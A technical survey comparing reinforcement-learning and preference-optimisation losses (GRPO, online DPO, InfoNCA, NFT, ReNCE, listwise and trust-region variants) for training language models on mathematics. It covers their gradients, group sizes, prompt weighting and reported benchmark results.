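Refreshing the reference model did not prevent a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the mathematics runs, entropy dropped sharply under GRPO and every version of DPO except the offline one. That exception may not be real, because Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the sampled answers, which in the offline run did not come from the model being trained. Low entropy is a concern because a model that writes nearly the same solution every time produces fewer mixed groups.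 Rewarding entropy, at several strengths, did not reliably keep it stable.

*DAPO* (2025) reports more success in GRPO-style training by raising only the upper clipping limit. The usual limit of 1.2 tends to keep rare tokens rare, because a 20% increase in a very small probability is still very small. Raising the limit could not have helped Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs. They made only one update per batch, so the probability ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

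Falling entropy is also different from training collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that, across several models and datasets, collapse during training with verifiable rewards consistently came with a sharp rise in entropy. Limiting updates likely to raise entropy made training more stable.

Adding a likelihood term on the correct answer was one of two changes to the DPO loss that made no difference on mathematics, although the term had helped in earlier work on iterative DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that it had little effect because the probability of the correct answers did not fall much in their runs. The term can be essential in other settings. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a DPO-style loss on groups of eight answers. Without the likelihood term, average accuracy on mathematics was 38.2%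 after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. With the term and the same β, it was 46.5% after 1,139 steps.

The other change, averaging the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the group, made no substantial difference. One random pair gives the same gradient on average, so using all pairs only reduces the noise, and noise evidently did not limit these runs. Using all pairs had made DPO worse on UltraFeedback's graded scores, but with right-or-wrong marks two incorrect answers never form a pair. Adding the GRPO loss to the all-pairs version also made no substantial difference.

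### GRPO on older answers

Lanchantin and colleagues left open whether GRPO could also work with infrequent refreshes. *Humanline* (2025) compared online DPO, KTO and GRPO on instruction following and found that sampling new answers roughly every 32 steps did not degrade performance.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, made 1,024 updates between refreshes of the model that generated the answers, compared with about four in standard practice. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model stopped improving early. As the policy moved further from the model that generated the answers, clipping removed the gradient from a growing share of tokens. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored the early improvement, but the run later collapsed.

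They traced the collapse to incorrect answers whose probability training had repeatedly lowered. Once one token in such an answer has become very improbable, the current model would almost never reach the tokens after it. GRPO still trains on those later tokens because it uses each token's own probability ratio, which does not account for how unlikely the preceding text has become. Removing only the very improbable tokens from the loss did not prevent the collapse, but removing the rest of the answer after them did.

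μ-GRPO drops an entire incorrect answer if any of its tokens has a ratio below a very low threshold. It generated answers only four times over 4,096 updates. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average. GRPO can therefore learn from quite old answers, but only if it limits the influence of incorrect ones, much as TOPR does with fixed data.

### GRPO as a sum over pairs

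The similar results of online DPO and GRPO are easier to understand from GRPO's gradient. Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct, and write p = k/G for the group's pass rate. The rewards have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages are

correct: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p))

incorrect: −p / √(p(1 − p))

Let ḡ⁺ be the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the correct answers and ḡ⁻ its average over the incorrect ones. Correct answers make up a share p of the group and incorrect ones a share 1 − p. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the average of advantage times gradient is therefore

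p · (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ḡ⁺ − (1 − p) · p/√(p(1 − p)) · ḡ⁻ = √(p(1 − p)) · ( ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ )

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave an early derivation of GRPO as a weighted contrast between correct and incorrect answers. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the identity above is exact for any group size. The contrast remains under clipping, where the same weight multiplies the difference between average clipped scores for correct and incorrect answers (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, 2026).

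The difference ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ equals the average of g⁺ − g⁻ over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in the group. DPO also moves the model in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, weighting each pair by β · σ( r̂⁻ − r̂⁺ ). Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that DPO and GRPO share the same pairwise direction.

DPO is closest to GRPO when the reference model has just been refreshed, because every implicit reward is then zero and DPO weights every pair by β/2. Lanchantin and colleagues appear to have refreshed the reference at every update in their online mathematics run. If so, the sigmoid in the DPO loss only scaled the gradient by a constant, and the run differed from GRPO mainly in how it weighted prompts and in using one pair of responses per prompt instead of the whole group.

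Their GRPO formula also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the weight from √(p(1 − p)) to p(1 − p). For a group of eight, the weights are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard GRPO | GRPO without the division | DPO with a new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.5β |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.5β |
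| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5β |

Adam largely cancels any scaling factor shared by all prompts, so the relative weights matter more than their overall size. Compared with an evenly split group, a group with one correct answer gets 66% of the weight in standard GRPO, 44% in GRPO without division by the standard deviation of rewards, and 100% in DPO. DPO therefore puts relatively more weight than GRPO on problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The Meta results suggest this made little difference on NuminaMath.

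These weights are also why *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) concludes that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent. In its example, two answers have rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. If they are the only answers in the group, their GRPO advantages differ by 2.0, but adding two worse answers shrinks the difference to about 0.9. In DPO, the weight on a pair does not depend on any other answers. GRPO and DPO therefore push each pair in the same direction, but their total updates, summed over many pairs, can differ.

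### One-sided groups and PPO's baseline

The weight √(p(1 − p)) is zero for a one-sided group, which also gives DPO no pair. Bay and Yearick calculated from measured pass rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups are one-sided at the usual group size of eight.

PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's mean. Treat that prediction as a single number b for the whole answer. The average gradient over a group is then

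p(1 − b) · ḡ⁺ − (1 − p)b · ḡ⁻

This leaves −b · ḡ⁻ in an all-wrong group and (1 − b) · ḡ⁺ in an all-correct one, so PPO can still learn from both.

PPO's additional updates add less than they seem to, because subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward does not change the policy gradient averaged over fresh answers. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives an unbiased estimate of the same gradient, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. Over many groups sampled from the same policy, PPO and this form of GRPO would therefore push the model in the same direction on a given prompt, although GRPO gets all of its signal from mixed groups.

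One-sided groups can still affect the size and noise of PPO's updates. This may also explain the large gain Nie and colleagues found when they replaced group-relative advantages with fixed ones, since their change didn't alter the average update direction for each prompt either.

### Groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, tested whether GRPO can work with only two answers per prompt. Large groups are usually justified by their more accurate estimate of the expected reward, but two answers might be enough if GRPO's signal comes from contrasting correct answers with incorrect ones. In a group with one correct and one incorrect answer, the advantages are +1 and −1 and the gradient is 0.5(g⁺ − g⁻). Online DPO with a new reference has the same gradient apart from the factor β.

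A group of two gives a very noisy estimate of each advantage, but the noise averages out over many groups. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer gets +1 when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is 1 − p. An incorrect answer's average advantage is −p. Subtracting the true pass rate from the reward gives the same values.

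Wu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and two of them on a subset of the DAPO mathematics problems as well. Averaging their accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks gives:

| Model and training problems | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
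| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

By their calculation, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 while using 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% somewhat overstates the result because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. Counting only the improvement from training, groups of two still achieved between 85% and 103% of what groups of 16 did.

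Wu and colleagues' small-group runs may have been weaker on hard problems, because they sampled only an eighth as many answers and so came across fewer rare successes. Small groups have no disadvantage on hard problems if the total number of answers stays the same. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, eight groups of two and one group of 16 each have about a 15% chance of producing at least one group with both right and wrong answers.

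The DeepSeek model's results on the 2025 AIME are consistent with this. It solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. However, the difference is about three problems out of 30, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues sampled again whenever both answers in a group had the same mark. With this change, groups of two scored higher than groups of 16 and took less time. Lanchantin and colleagues also found limited benefits from larger groups, with GRPO reaching 55.7% on MATH500 with groups of four, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12.

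### Learning from groups with no correct answer

A group in which every answer is wrong can still provide a contrast if some answers are less wrong than others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a second language model as a judge of this. The judge reads each wrong answer alongside a reference solution and identifies the first incorrect step. If f is the share of steps before that error, the answer's reward is

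r = σ( a(f − c) )

where a sets how steeply the reward rises and c where it reaches one half. The reported settings are 10 and 0.5. Taking these as a and c, a five-step answer that first goes wrong at the second step has f = 0.2 and a reward of 0.05, and one that first goes wrong at the last step has f = 0.8 and a reward of 0.95. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual. A group still gives no signal if all its answers go wrong equally early.

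This method, SGPO, gives positive advantages to some wrong answers even when the whole group is wrong, because GRPO's advantages always average zero within a group. In a group of two where one answer goes wrong at the second step and the other at the fifth, the later failure gets an advantage of +1. Every token in that answer becomes more likely, including the mistake. SGPO therefore relies on the benefit from the correct early steps outweighing the harm from reinforcing the error.

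Chen and colleagues trained five models on AIME problems from 1997 to 2023, with groups of eight. They used the judge only on all-wrong groups and only in the first three of 12 passes over the data, and estimate that it added at most 2.5% to the training time. The table gives the average over nine mathematics tests:

| Model | Before | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9 to 66.2 |
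| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

The range for the first model covers four judges. SGPO beat GRPO on average with every model, although not on every test. Most of the differences are around one point, but GRPO gained only between 0.3 and 1.5 points over the starting models. Repeating the first model's training four times with one of the judges lowered its average from 65.4 to 64.9, so a one-point lead from a single run is only weak evidence.

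Chen and colleagues tested the all-wrong groups on their own in an offline experiment. They sampled six answers to each problem in LIMO, a small set of hard mathematics problems, then trained one copy of each model only on groups with no correct answer, using the judge's rewards, and another copy only on correct answers. Training on the all-wrong groups raised the average score over four benchmarks by 1.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on correct answers alone raised it by 0.7 and 1.5 points.

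All-wrong groups can therefore be about as useful as correct answers when something distinguishes between the failures. Here a language model judged them using a reference solution, which provides more information than a checker's mark. The judge needs that solution for comparison, though Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to be able to solve the problems itself. They expect less benefit when wrong answers are short or go wrong almost immediately, as often happens on the problems a model finds hardest.

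## Contrastive losses over many answers, trained on fresh samples

The original InfoNCA experiments used fixed answers from a dataset, but the loss can also train on answers that the model samples during training. Several research groups have tried this on mathematics, or something close to it, usually with changes meant to keep training stable.

### The first update on fresh answers

Suppose InfoNCA's reference is the model that has just sampled the answers. At the first update, the loss then pushes answer i with weight w_i − 1/K, where w_i is its label. If each answer scores 1 or 0, these pushes add up over the group to

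β · (W − p) · ( ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ )

Here p is the share of correct answers, W is the sum of their labels, and ḡ⁺ and ḡ⁻ are again the average gradients of log-probability for correct and incorrect answers. GRPO's first update has the same direction, with weight √(p(1 − p)). The two methods therefore start out alike on any one prompt and differ only in how much each prompt counts. For groups of eight, leaving out β, the weights are:

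| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | InfoNCA, α = 1 | InfoNCA, α near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a prompt the model solved once and one it solved seven times, whereas InfoNCA with a small α gives the harder prompt seven times the weight of the easier one.

### InfoNCA run online

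The closest test of the original loss is a baseline in *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another method. Its first author, Huayu Chen, was also first author of the InfoNCA and NCA paper. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare their method with iterative DPO, but they sampled 16 answers to each question and had no ready-made pairs, so they used InfoNCA instead. They divided the label equally among the correct answers and gave incorrect ones zero, which corresponds to InfoNCA with α near zero.

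Training was unstable, so they added an ordinary fine-tuning term. They tried three values of β and reported the best. All the runs started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and made 16 updates between rounds of sampling. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 48.3 |
| InfoNCA with a fine-tuning term | 48.9 |
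| GRPO | 49.5 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 49.8 |
| DAPO | 51.2 |
| NFT | 51.7 |

InfoNCA scored within 0.6 points of GRPO, too close to rank the two, and 2.3 points below DAPO. It beat fine-tuning on correct answers by only 0.6 points, so the added fine-tuning term may account for much of its score.

The cause of the instability is uncertain. The loss as printed uses the probability ratio π/π_old, where InfoNCA uses the logarithm of that ratio. This is probably a misprint, because only the logarithm gives DPO when there are two answers. If the code did use the plain ratio, which can become very large over a long answer, the instability may have little to do with InfoNCA.

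This therefore tests a slightly modified InfoNCA. None of the studies in this section compares InfoNCA with PPO, and none trains NCA on fresh answers. NCA might not have needed a fine-tuning term, because it already resists a fall in the probability of the best answers, but this is a guess based on its formula.

### NFT: learning from incorrect answers

Negative-aware fine-tuning, or NFT, starts from fine-tuning on correct answers and adds a way to use the incorrect ones. If the old policy solves a prompt with probability p, it is a mixture of two distributions:

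π_old = p · π⁺ + (1 − p) · π⁻

π⁺ is the distribution of its correct answers and π⁻ that of its incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on correct answers moves the model π towards π⁺. If π had reached π⁺, the incorrect answers would have to follow (π_old − pπ) / (1 − p). NFT also trains π so that this implied distribution fits the incorrect answers. With R = π/π_old, the losses are

−log R for a correct answer

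−log( (1 − pR) / (1 − p) ) for an incorrect answer

NFT applies them token by token and multiplies them by a weight for the prompt. At the first update, R is 1 and the average gradient over a group is p(ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻). A prompt weight of √((1 − p)/p) makes this equal GRPO's gradient. The two methods can differ only in later updates on the same batch, where GRPO's clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, while NFT changes it gradually.

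NFT and DAPO performed similarly, which fits their common starting point. NFT led by 0.5 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and trailed by 0.7 with a 32-billion-parameter one (59.2% against 59.9%). Learning from incorrect answers helped NFT beat fine-tuning on correct answers alone, by 3.4 points with the smaller model and 6.4 with the larger. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimate that correct answers alone provided 80% of the best gain with the larger model.

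The loss for an incorrect answer rises steeply as the answer becomes more probable, and Chen and colleagues got worse results when they let this penalty grow almost without limit. Offline training with FPA and TOPR also worked better with a limited penalty on incorrect answers.

NFT's loss needs only one answer and the prompt's pass rate, so it can be computed on unpaired data, but it provides little or no training signal from incorrect answers when the pass rate is near zero. If the model fails all 16 attempts, the estimated pass rate is zero and the loss for an incorrect answer is −log 1, which is zero for any policy. A better estimate from elsewhere would hardly help, because at a pass rate of 1%, an incorrect answer changes the policy about a hundredth as much as a correct one. NFT drops groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect before training.

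### ReNCE

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, made more extensive changes to the contrastive loss. Their method samples a group of answers from the current model and splits it into the set P, which has the highest reward in the group, and the set N, which contains the rest. It then maximises

(1/|P|) · Σ_{y in P} log( exp(s(y)) / [ exp(s(y)) + Σ_{y′ in N} exp(s(y′)) ] ) − λ · KL( π_old ‖ π )

with the score

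s(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) + α · ( r_max − r(y) )

Each of the best answers thus has to stand out against all the worse ones. The α here scales a reward margin and has nothing to do with InfoNCA's α. The differences from InfoNCA are:

| | InfoNCA | ReNCE |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Frozen starting model | The model that sampled the answers |
| Labels | Softmax of the scaled rewards | Equal for the best answers, zero for the rest |
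| Each comparison includes | All K answers | One best answer and all the worse ones |
| Reward margin | None | Raises the scores of worse answers |
| Separate KL penalty | None | Towards the sampling model |
| Prompts used | All | Those with some correct answers, but no more than half |

ReNCE leaves the other best answers out of each comparison, so its loss has no term that pushes a correct answer down. InfoNCA's loss can do so. With four correct answers and equal labels, its target for each is a quarter of the group's probability, and it pushes down any answer whose share grows beyond that.

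It also changes the weights on prompts. Without the margin, ReNCE's first update has the familiar direction ḡ⁺ − ḡ⁻ and a weight of β · n/(n + 1), where n is the number of incorrect answers. For groups of eight with one, two, four and seven correct answers, the weights are 0.88β, 0.86β, 0.80β and 0.50β.

The margin depends on the rewards, which were 1 for a correct answer in the required box, 0.1 for a boxed but incorrect answer and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.5, the margin adds 0.45 to the score of a boxed incorrect answer and 0.5 to the score of an unboxed one, so the model has to lower these scores further to reach the same loss. Zhang and Stratos argue that early updates would be weak without the margin, but it strengthens them only slightly. In a group with four correct answers and four boxed incorrect ones, it raises the weight of an early update from 0.80 to 0.86.

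The KL penalty keeps the model close to the one that sampled the answers. Its coefficient adapts during training to hold the divergence near a target of 0.01.

ReNCE filters prompts more strictly than DAPO, which removes only groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. ReNCE skips any prompt with more than half of its answers correct, and removes it permanently if more than 80% are correct. It also skips prompts with no correct answers, but these can return later if the model improves.

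### The ReNCE test

Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B on the DAPO and MATH problems with eight samples per prompt. Each round of training used 512 prompts, and each final score averages four attempts at every test problem. The table splits the average over six benchmarks into the two AIME sets (2024 and 2025) and the other four:

| Method | All six | Two AIME sets | Other four | Rounds of sampling |
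|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 25.9 | 56.7 | – |
| GRPO | 60.3 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 200 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 80 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8 | 34.6 | 69.4 | 80 |
| ReNCE | 63.0 | 48.3 | 70.3 | 50 |

ReNCE's lead over DAPO comes entirely from AIME. Each AIME set has 30 problems, attempted four times each, and ReNCE got nine more of those 120 attempts right than DAPO on the 2025 set and five more on the 2024 set. On the other four benchmarks, DAPO was ahead by 1.1 points. Without AIME, semi-online DPO also rises from last place among the trained models to two points above GRPO. DPO's low overall score is therefore weak evidence against Meta's finding that online DPO matches GRPO.

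The unequal numbers of rounds make it hard to compare how much compute the methods used. ReNCE trained on the fewest groups, but its filter rejected more of them, so it had to sample more answers to fill each round. The number of updates is another possible measure. ReNCE and GRPO each made 800 updates, while DAPO and DPO made 1,280. GRPO made four updates per round because it did better with four than with 16. None of these counts gives the total number of sampled answers, which would matter most for compute.

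Only ReNCE had the stricter filter in the main comparison. Zhang and Stratos also tried both filters with ReNCE and DAPO, and ran a DPO-style pairwise loss with the stricter one:

| Loss | Removing one-sided groups only | At most half correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| DPO on all pairs | 57.8 | 60.2 |

ReNCE scores 1.5 points higher than DAPO with the stricter filter and 2.9 points lower with the ordinary one. With the ordinary filter, ReNCE improved early and then diverged, and semi-online DPO behaved similarly. The contrastive losses evidently needed the stricter filter, while DAPO did not.

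Zhang and Stratos suggest that easy prompts provide a weak and noisy contrast. The formula suggests a different problem, which is that rare mistakes get a large push. When seven of eight answers are correct, the one incorrect answer gets a push of 0.50β at the first update, compared with 0.20β for each incorrect answer in an evenly split group. GRPO concentrates its push in much the same way, but DAPO's clipping limits the harm. ReNCE and DPO have no clipping, so a few unlucky mistakes on easy prompts could do more harm, though nobody has tested this explanation.

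### What the ReNCE ablations can distinguish

With the filter fixed and the margin removed, Zhang and Stratos also compared four contrastive losses. ReNCE's loss scored 62.9. A softmax over the whole group, which is InfoNCA with α near zero and the sampling model as reference, scored 60.6. DPO on one random pair and DPO on all pairs both scored 60.2.

The softmax run is the second that comes close to testing InfoNCA online. As in the NFT comparison, it finished level with GRPO (60.3) and slightly below DAPO, but it used a KL penalty and a strict filter instead of the fine-tuning term.

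The gap between ReNCE's loss and the others is harder to explain. On a fresh group, all four losses push the model in the same direction on average, and the stricter filter removes the easy prompts on which their weights differ most. Each round's 512 prompts supplied 16 updates of 32 prompts each, so each group was apparently used for only one update, before the model had moved far from the reference. Small differences could still add up over 800 updates, but one would not expect them to produce a gap of more than two points.

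Another ablation suggests that chance affects the scores. Replacing the margin with a constant lowered the average from 63.0 to 61.2, although the loss hardly changed. If the constant applied only to incorrect answers, it added 0.5 to the scores of boxed ones, compared with 0.45 before. If it applied to every answer, it cancelled out, making the loss the same as in the run without a margin, which averaged 62.9. Training with nearly identical losses can therefore give averages almost two points apart, a larger gap than ReNCE's lead over DAPO.

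The evidence on freshness also rests on a one-point drop in a single run. Removing the KL penalty lowered the average to 61.4, mainly through a drop on the 2024 AIME. Making 128 updates between rounds as well lowered it to 60.4. Zhang and Stratos conclude that staying close to on-policy data is critical, which the results suggest but do not establish.

### Listwise Policy Optimization

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same loss as InfoNCA from reinforcement learning. It restricts the shared objective, reward minus a KL penalty, to the K sampled answers, so the normaliser is a sum of only K terms. For fresh answers, the best distribution over the group, w, is given by InfoNCA's labels with a coefficient τ in place of α. The model's own distribution over the group, P, is the softmax of log(π/π_old). Training moves P towards w, which Qu and colleagues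 call a projection.

The distance is commonly measured by forward or reverse KL divergence. Minimising the forward divergence, KL(w ‖ P), gives InfoNCA's loss with β = 1 and the sampling model as reference. In practice, Qu and colleagues also clip each token's log-ratio as in PPO. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(P ‖ w), gives exactly GRPO's gradient at the first update if τ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so GRPO can be read as an approximate projection onto a softmax target.

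The forward version heavily penalizes the model for assigning little probability to any answer with a substantial label, so it should preserve several correct solutions to a problem. With GRPO's τ, it also gives more weight to hard prompts. For groups of eight answers with one, four and seven correct, the weights on the first update are 0.62, 0.38 and 0.12, compared with GRPO's 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33.

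To separate the choice of projection from the choice of τ, Qu and colleagues matched τ to three existing methods. These were GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward. They trained two Qwen3 base models on MATH with eight answers per prompt and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and matching method | Existing method | Forward | Reverse |
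|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| 1.7B, GRPO without division | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 8B, GRPO without division | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 |
| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

The forward version scored higher in all six comparisons, by an average of 1.9 points. In five of the six, it also solved more problems at least once in several attempts, which fits the expectation that it preserves variety. On a 14-billion-parameter model with a larger set of problems, it took 70 steps to reach the best accuracy that GRPO achieved in 200.

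This is the best evidence so far that an InfoNCA-like loss can do better than GRPO on fresh answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The reverse version finished 2.5 points ahead of GRPO on the smaller model, even though it made only two updates per round and the first is the same as GRPO's. When Qu and colleagues made one update per round on an arithmetic puzzle, the two training curves were practically indistinguishable, as the theory predicts. Either the second update matters a great deal on mathematics or some of the 2.5-point lead is due to chance.

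Another test shows why comparing answers within the group matters. When Qu and colleagues kept the labels but trained on −Σ w_i log π(y_i|x), without normalising over the group, accuracy fell severely. That loss raises the probability of every answer with a positive label, including incorrect ones, and if all the answers in a group are wrong, it reinforces them equally.

Like InfoNCA, the normalised loss cannot learn from single answers. Qu and colleagues suggest comparing a single answer's reward with an average over the batch, but they have not tested this.

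*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) proposed a similar forward projection and tested whether it helps when rewards are rare. A small transformer had to reverse strings of binary tokens and got a reward only if the whole output was right. With ten-token strings and eight attempts per prompt, the transformer failed on 7.4% of strings after training with this method and on 50.4% after GRPO. Kaddour attributes part of the advantage to the weighting, because GRPO's updates shrink on prompts that the model rarely solves, while the projection's updates remain large. Random guessing solves a ten-token string about once in a thousand attempts, so the task does test learning from rare success, but it is far simpler than mathematical reasoning.

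### Trust Region Preference Approximation

*Trust Region Preference Approximation* (TRPA; Su, Xie et al., 2025) kept DPO's pairwise loss and added a KL penalty towards the sampling model, as ReNCE later did. TRPA sorts answers into four levels by format and correctness and pairs answers from different levels.

Unlike the other methods in this section, TRPA also learns from one-sided groups. When all the answers are correct, it drops the worse answer's term from the DPO loss and trains on −log σ(r̂). When all are equally bad, it drops the better answer's term and trains on −log σ(−r̂). These are the two halves of binary cross-entropy on the implicit reward, so TRPA uses a paired loss for mixed groups and an unpaired loss for one-sided ones. No published ablation isolates the benefit of adding the unpaired loss.

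Su and colleagues justify the method with a proof that the usual best policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, does not minimize the online DPO loss. The loss is averaged over pairs sampled from the policy itself, so changing the policy changes both the loss on each pair and the mix of pairs. At the usual best policy, the predicted preferences match the true ones, and a small change has no effect on the loss for a given pair. The mix of pairs still affects the average, because even a perfect prediction leaves a loss equal to the uncertainty of the preference. That loss is 0.69 for two equally good answers and 0.19 for two whose rewards differ by 3. The policy can therefore lower its average loss by moving away from the usual best policy, towards answers that form pairs with a clearer preference.

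Subtracting the uncertainty from the loss solves the problem, because the remainder is a KL divergence that is zero for every pair at the best policy. TRPA cannot compute this correction, so Su and colleagues instead prove that the loss on old samples bounds the corrected loss on new ones as long as the policy changes little, which is why they use the KL penalty.

The proof has little bearing on online DPO as developers normally run it. Each update treats the sampled answers as fixed data, so the gradient contains no term for the changing mix of pairs, and the best policy is a stationary point after all. TRPA treats its samples the same way. The proof also excludes preferences that are certain, such as those a checker produces when it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

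Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. TRPA raised average accuracy from 19% to 94%, while GRPO reached roughly the level of DeepSeek-R1, at 81%. However, TRPA ended below GRPO without a separate change that multiplies β when the better answer in a pair is fully correct.

TRPA raised a distilled DeepSeek model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 57% to 63%, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose to about the original model's score with a 32,000-token limit, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the shorter limit. Su and colleagues did not train the same model with GRPO on these problems.

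## Eight training methods compared at four model sizes

Most of the comparisons so far come from studies promoting one of the methods, and each study used its own code and settings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared existing methods in a single codebase, oxRL, without proposing a new one. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs.

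### The design

The training problems came from GSM8K. Li built the preference pairs from answers the models gave to these problems before training, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's worked solutions. Every run used the same optimiser and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the stated settings amount to only about 150 updates of eight prompts each. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

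The main comparison covers supervised fine-tuning, four preference losses and three versions of GRPO. Two of the preference losses are DPO and KTO. The third, IPO, replaces DPO's logarithm with a squared error, so the gap in implicit reward has a fixed target:

L_IPO = ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ − 1/2 )² / β²

The fourth, SimPO, drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks for a margin γ between them:

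L_SimPO = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − β · log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻| − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Among the online methods, SGRPO clips each token's probability ratio, as standard GRPO does. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, and CISPO uses the clipped ratio only as a weight on each token's gradient. All three sampled four answers per prompt and used no KL penalty.

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set in percent:

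| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

SGRPO was the best method at 1.5B, and SimPO was the worst offline method. At 7B, SimPO was the best of the offline methods and supervised training was the worst. Li did not run any online methods at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs, so the results don't show whether SGRPO would have kept its lead on a larger model.

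### The online result at 1.5B

At 1.5B, SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO, a large gap compared with the variation between seeds, which was about 0.6 points for each method. SGRPO also used roughly eight times as much GPU time as DPO. At 0.5B, SGRPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took 46 times as long to train.

Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems for online training to make use of the model's own correct answers. The pass rates support this only weakly. If every problem were equally hard, about 58% of groups of four would contain both correct and incorrect answers at the smallest model's starting accuracy, and about 77% would at the next model's. That increase is hardly enough to turn a small deficit into a nine-point lead.

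Li also interprets the result as partly contradicting the argument that GRPO is a form of DPO, but the two may be compatible. The argument relies on writing GRPO's gradient as a sum over pairs, and it applies to DPO trained on newly generated answers. Li's DPO runs used fixed pairs, which could explain the gap.

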